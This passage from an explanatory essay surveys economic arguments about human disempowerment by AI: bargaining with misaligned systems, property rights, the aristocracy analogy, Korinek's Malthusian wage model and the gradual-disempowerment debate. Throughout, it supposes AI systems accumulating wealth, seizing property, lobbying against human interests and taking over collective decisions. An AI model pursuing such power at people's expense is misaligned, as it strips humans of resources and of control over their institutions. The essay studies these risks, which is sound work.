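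Limiting growth would cost AI systems much more than setting aside a territory for people. If pollution rules that kept the planet habitable cut AI growth from 30 to 29 percent a year, the AI economy would be about a third smaller after 50 years. People might therefore find it easier to bargain for a territory than for clean air everywhere else.

AI systems could also give up less by making peace with only some people. A government or a group of company owners might accept a deal that kept them rich and left everyone else out. A deal that only preserved today's living standards would leave about 6.5 billion people living on less than $30 a day, roughly the poverty line in rich countries.

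Barnett does not claim that a settlement is certain. He estimates a chance of around 5 percent that misaligned systems will directly cause human extinction if AI transforms the economy this century. The blogger replies that this is a lot of risk to accept, especially if the likely bargain is poor.

### Retirees and the people who protect them

Barnett expects people to live on what they own rather than by threats. When readers asked what people could trade once machines did nearly everything better, he answered that they would still own land, businesses and investments. Retirees already live on such assets and on government welfare without working. The rest of society could easily overpower any retiree and take everything they own, but it maintains laws that prevent this. Barnett thinks similar laws could protect people from AI systems that were collectively far stronger.

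AI systems that owned property under the same law as people would have a reason to keep that law intact, since a court that let one AI system seize a family's shares might later let another seize that system's shares. But property law can protect one group without protecting another. In 1832 the United States Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. The Cherokee also had treaties and a written constitution, but the federal government, which alone could enforce the judgment, wanted them gone. In 1838 soldiers drove them out, and perhaps 4,000 died.

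Younger people have a reason to protect retirees because they expect to retire themselves. AI systems would not expect to retire, so people would need some other reason to count on protection.

One reader asked Barnett whether people would earn the same return on their capital as AI systems. If they didn't, AI systems could eventually own nearly everything without breaking any laws. Suppose AI systems start with 1 percent of all wealth and reinvest everything at 10 percent a year. If people earn the same return but spend 3 percent of their wealth each year, AI systems become richer than people after about 166 years. If people earn only 7 percent and still spend 3 percent of their wealth, this happens after about 82 years.

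Some of this gap already exists among people. Trammell notes that private firms, which most savers cannot invest in, held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent today. Houses make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a cheap house contributes nothing to an automated economy. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no shares at all. AI advisers might narrow the gap by finding better investments for small savers, if they acted in the savers' interests. People with nothing to invest would depend on welfare, and therefore on whoever controlled the government.

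### What happened to Europe's landowners

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, doubts that owning capital would preserve people's share even if everyone obeyed the law. His main evidence is the European aristocracy. It entered the Industrial Revolution controlling most governments and owning most of the land, which was then the main form of capital, but became a minor force within two centuries.

Millidge's explanation begins with the aristocrats' farmland, which came to earn far less than factories, canals and railways. A manufacturer could start with one small loan and reinvest the profits. In theory, an aristocrat could have sold land and bought a piece of everything new, much as an investor today might buy an index fund. But index funds mostly hold companies that are already large, while much of the growth in a changing economy comes from firms too young to be in the index. Some of those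 firms never need outside money.

Landowners also could not collect the gains as rent. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could charge a tenant nearly everything above the cost of living. A cotton mill's profits were harder to predict, and the mill's owner knew more about them than the landlord did. Suppose a site was worth £1,000 a year to a manufacturer and £100 to any farmer. If several landlords competed for the manufacturer, he might get a site for little more than £100 and keep the difference.

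Small losses of this kind compound. Suppose the original owners start with all the wealth, and each time the economy doubles, their wealth grows by only 80 percent because newcomers capture the rest of the growth. Their share falls by a tenth with each doubling and drops below half after seven. At 3 percent annual growth that takes about 164 years, but at 30 percent it takes about 18. Millidge adds that owners may lose control before they lose their shares, because managers know much more about a business than its investors do. AI managers would have an even greater advantage.

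This argument assumes that AI systems could keep the wealth that existing owners failed to capture. The wealth that the aristocracy failed to capture went to manufacturers and workers, who could own it. If AI systems could not own anything, this wealth would go to other people.

The aristocrats also could not own the people who did the work. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, notes that someone with 1 percent of the world's capital receives only about 0.3 percent of its income, because most income goes to workers. If machines did all the work, someone who owned 1 percent of them would receive about 1 percent. Existing fortunes would therefore last longer than the aristocracy's did if the machines served their owners faithfully, so Millidge's comparison works best for AI systems with goals of their own.

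Historians date the decline of landed wealth to long after the first factories opened. W. D. Rubinstein found in *Men of Property* (1981) that landowners still made up more than half of Britain's richest men until about 1880, a century after cotton mills began to spread. Many owned land with coal under it or towns growing across it. The Grosvenor family became very rich by developing its land in London. These families did well because the new economy needed their land, and nobody could make more of it.

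David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990) traces the collapse from the 1880s. Cheap grain from overseas cut farm rents, and a wider franchise weakened landowners' hold on Parliament. The top rate of death duty rose from 8 percent in 1894 to 40 percent in 1919, and many families sold land after the First World War. Foreign competition and politics seem to have done at least as much damage as missed investments.

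Some of Millidge's readers objected that the heirs are still very rich, and in Britain many are. Guy Shrubsole estimated in *Who Owns England?* (2019) that the aristocracy and gentry still own about 30 percent of England. Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins traced families with rare surnames from 1858 to 2012 and found that each generation kept roughly 70 to 75 percent of its parents' advantage in wealth. At 72 percent, about a fifth of the advantage remains after five generations.

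Today's titled landowners come disproportionately from the families that kept their land. Eighteenth-century Europe had 3 or 4 million nobles, many with little land. The Bolsheviks took Russia's estates without payment in 1917, and in 1945 the authorities in the Soviet zone of Germany seized every estate larger than 100 hectares. The heirs who stayed rich also lost most of their political power. The House of Lords gave up its veto over most laws in 1911, and most hereditary peers lost their seats in 1999.

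### How a smaller share can make people poorer

British landowners prospered as long as they owned assets the new economy needed. People who sold such assets to AI systems, or never owned any, could become poorer even as total wealth grew.

The economist Anton Korinek modelled how this might happen in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018). His model treats people and machines alike, as agents that supply work and use resources to maintain themselves and multiply. The title refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows until the food supply stops it. In Korinek's version, growing populations of people and machines draw on the same limited land and energy.

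In the simplest case, machines can do any work that people do. As long as a machine earns more than its upkeep, it pays to build another. Competition between machines therefore pushes their pay down to the cost of running them. People doing the same work can earn no more per task than a machine does, so

human wage = machine upkeep × (human productivity ÷ machine productivity)

Suppose a machine does four times as much work as a person and costs 1 unit a year to run. A person doing the same work then earns 0.25 units a year. If a person needs 1 unit a year to live, nobody can live on wages alone.

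Land rent moves the other way. The following table applies Korinek's equations to an economy in which land and work each receive half of all income. The human population stays fixed, and people own all the land in equal shares.

| Machine's output compared with a person's | Wage | Land rent per person | Total income per person | People's share of all income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
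| 4 times | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 63% |
| 10 times | 0.10 | 2.50 | 2.60 | 52% |
| 100 times | 0.01 | 25.00 | 25.01 | 50% |

When people own all the land, they grow richer as their share falls because they collect all the rent. If AI systems own half the land and machines are four times as productive as people, the AI systems spend their rent on more machines, which pushes wages down further, to 0.16. Each person also receives 0.78 in rent, for a total of 0.94, less than the 1 unit needed to live. The economy is more than three times its original size, but people are poorer than they were without machines.

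If machines were 100 times as productive, people with half the land would still have nearly 19 units each, and they could survive on the rent from about 2 percent of it. In this example, losing land is most dangerous while machines are only moderately better than people. Very productive machines would help less if people's food and homes still took up a fixed amount of land, because growth elsewhere would not reduce the share they needed.

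*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people differ from the horses that engines replaced, partly because people own AI systems and will spend the gains on things other people make. But its author agreed with a reader who pointed out that comparative advantage guarantees that people will have work, not that it will pay enough to buy food.

Korinek's general result is that if machines keep improving, human wages and the human population fall towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

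1. People keep all the scarce resources, and AI systems have no property rights.
2. AI systems have no use for the scarce resources that go into what people consume.
3. AI systems cannot do without something that only human labour can produce.

The first condition would rule out the private-law rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, at least for land and energy. The second looks unlikely on Earth, because data centres and farms compete for land, and both people and machines need energy. It would be easier to meet if AI systems grew mostly in space. Nobody can say whether the third would last.

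In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), Korinek lists less drastic policies. Governments could pay everyone a subsistence income, steer technological progress, or create a "human reservation" by giving people restricted property rights. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz explain that AI systems could earn more from land than people could, so they would offer high prices, and people who cared less about the distant future would be tempted to sell. A ban on selling would let people keep using their land however expensive it became. Because people use energy up, they would need a permanent yearly allowance of it.

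The human population could decline without famine. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that people might decide they could not afford enough children to replace themselves, given the price of housing and education.

Korinek thinks this may already have begun. The Darden School of Business's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* reports that he sees firms such as Google and Facebook as early examples of artificially intelligent agents, because they gather wealth and spend growing amounts on improving themselves. But people still own those firms as shareholders, so the firms' growth is better evidence of inequality among people than of a loss by people as a whole.

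### Institutions that no longer need people

A guaranteed income or a ban on selling land would last only as long as governments upheld it. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, extends the argument that governments serve people because they need them to institutions in general. Firms need workers and customers, and a culture that harmed the people who practised it would tend to die out. If AI systems could fill all these roles, institutions could thrive while people did badly.

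This could happen without any AI system planning it. A firm that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to one that didn't, and a government that did the same might fall behind its rivals. Losses in one area would also weaken people's defences in others. For example, voters might demand a tax on automated firms to protect human jobs. The firms could use their profits to lobby against it and fund persuasive media, and a lower tax would leave them with more money for the next campaign.

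In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen was unconvinced by Kulveit and colleagues' argument and asked when people had ever been in control. He also expected AI to be fairly decentralised, with many checks and balances and plenty of human ownership, because developers were already copying advanced models cheaply. Decentralisation would make it harder for one company or AI system to dominate the rest. But the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe works through competition, so more competitors could strengthen it.

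*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a more detailed objection. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the systems' running costs, as in Korinek's model. If they earn more than that, governments can tax them. For example, if AI systems earned 90 percent of all income, a 50 percent tax paid out to people would raise people's share from 10 to 55 percent. People with that much money could also shape culture through what they chose to buy.

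The tax is the weak point, since Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would keep acting for people they no longer needed. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, most people could lose power this way, but that power would probably go to a small group of capital owners, executives and officials. If AI systems did what they were told, the heads of a few governments and companies could ask them for honest warnings and agree to stop before losing control. By the essay's guess, everyone losing power despite reliable AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

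For someone without capital, it may hardly matter whether a few people or AI systems end up in charge, although only control by AI systems would reduce humanity's total share.

The same essay describes how even the powerful might lose. People who let AI systems pursue the systems' own preferences some of the time might get better results than people who insisted on full control. Those who gave up some control would each gain relative to other people while humanity's total share fell, and many would come to believe that this was fine. The ten countries in the earlier example were in a similar position, since each did better by making a deal that left all of them behind.

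It is also unclear whether people could respond once they saw the problem. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow loss of influence would give them time to understand it and to use AI systems against it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) instead treats short-sighted policymaking as part of the cause of that loss.

People might also lose the skills they needed to take back control. According to *The enrichment paradox* (2026), doctors who had used AI help in colonoscopies for 12 weeks found precancerous growths at a 21 percent lower rate once they lost that help. The paper's model assumes that learning requires both some existing ability and practice, and that people forget what they don't practise. In the model, human skill holds up until AI capability reaches about 0.85 on the paper's scale, then collapses, but requiring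 people to do 20 percent of tasks without AI preserves most of their ability. The colonoscopy result shows that skills can fade quickly, but nobody has observed a whole society crossing the model's threshold.

Evidence about everyday use is also limited. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies patterns of disempowerment in people's use of language models, and does not treat deference to a model as harmful in itself. It suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems alone. If those teams do better work but express values that people without AI would not, important decisions could drift away from human values while people still hold the jobs.

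*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. Millions of people who had lost their livelihoods might strike, riot or elect a government that halted AI progress, but they would have to act while it still depended on their labour or votes.

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose a way to measure how close people are to losing control of collective decisions. Their model tracks decisive coalitions, which are groups large enough to settle a question regardless of what everyone else wants. On a five-member board that decides by majority, any three members form one. If AI systems hold two of the seats, the three people can still outvote them. If an AI system takes a third seat, the AI members can decide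 every question themselves, and the two remaining people need an AI member's support to pass anything.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend setting a minimum level of human participation in areas such as democratic government and the military, and checking regularly whether people could still take decisions back. A rule that kept three people on the board would preserve a human majority, but that majority would have much less control if AI systems chose which proposals reached the board, a danger that Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control.
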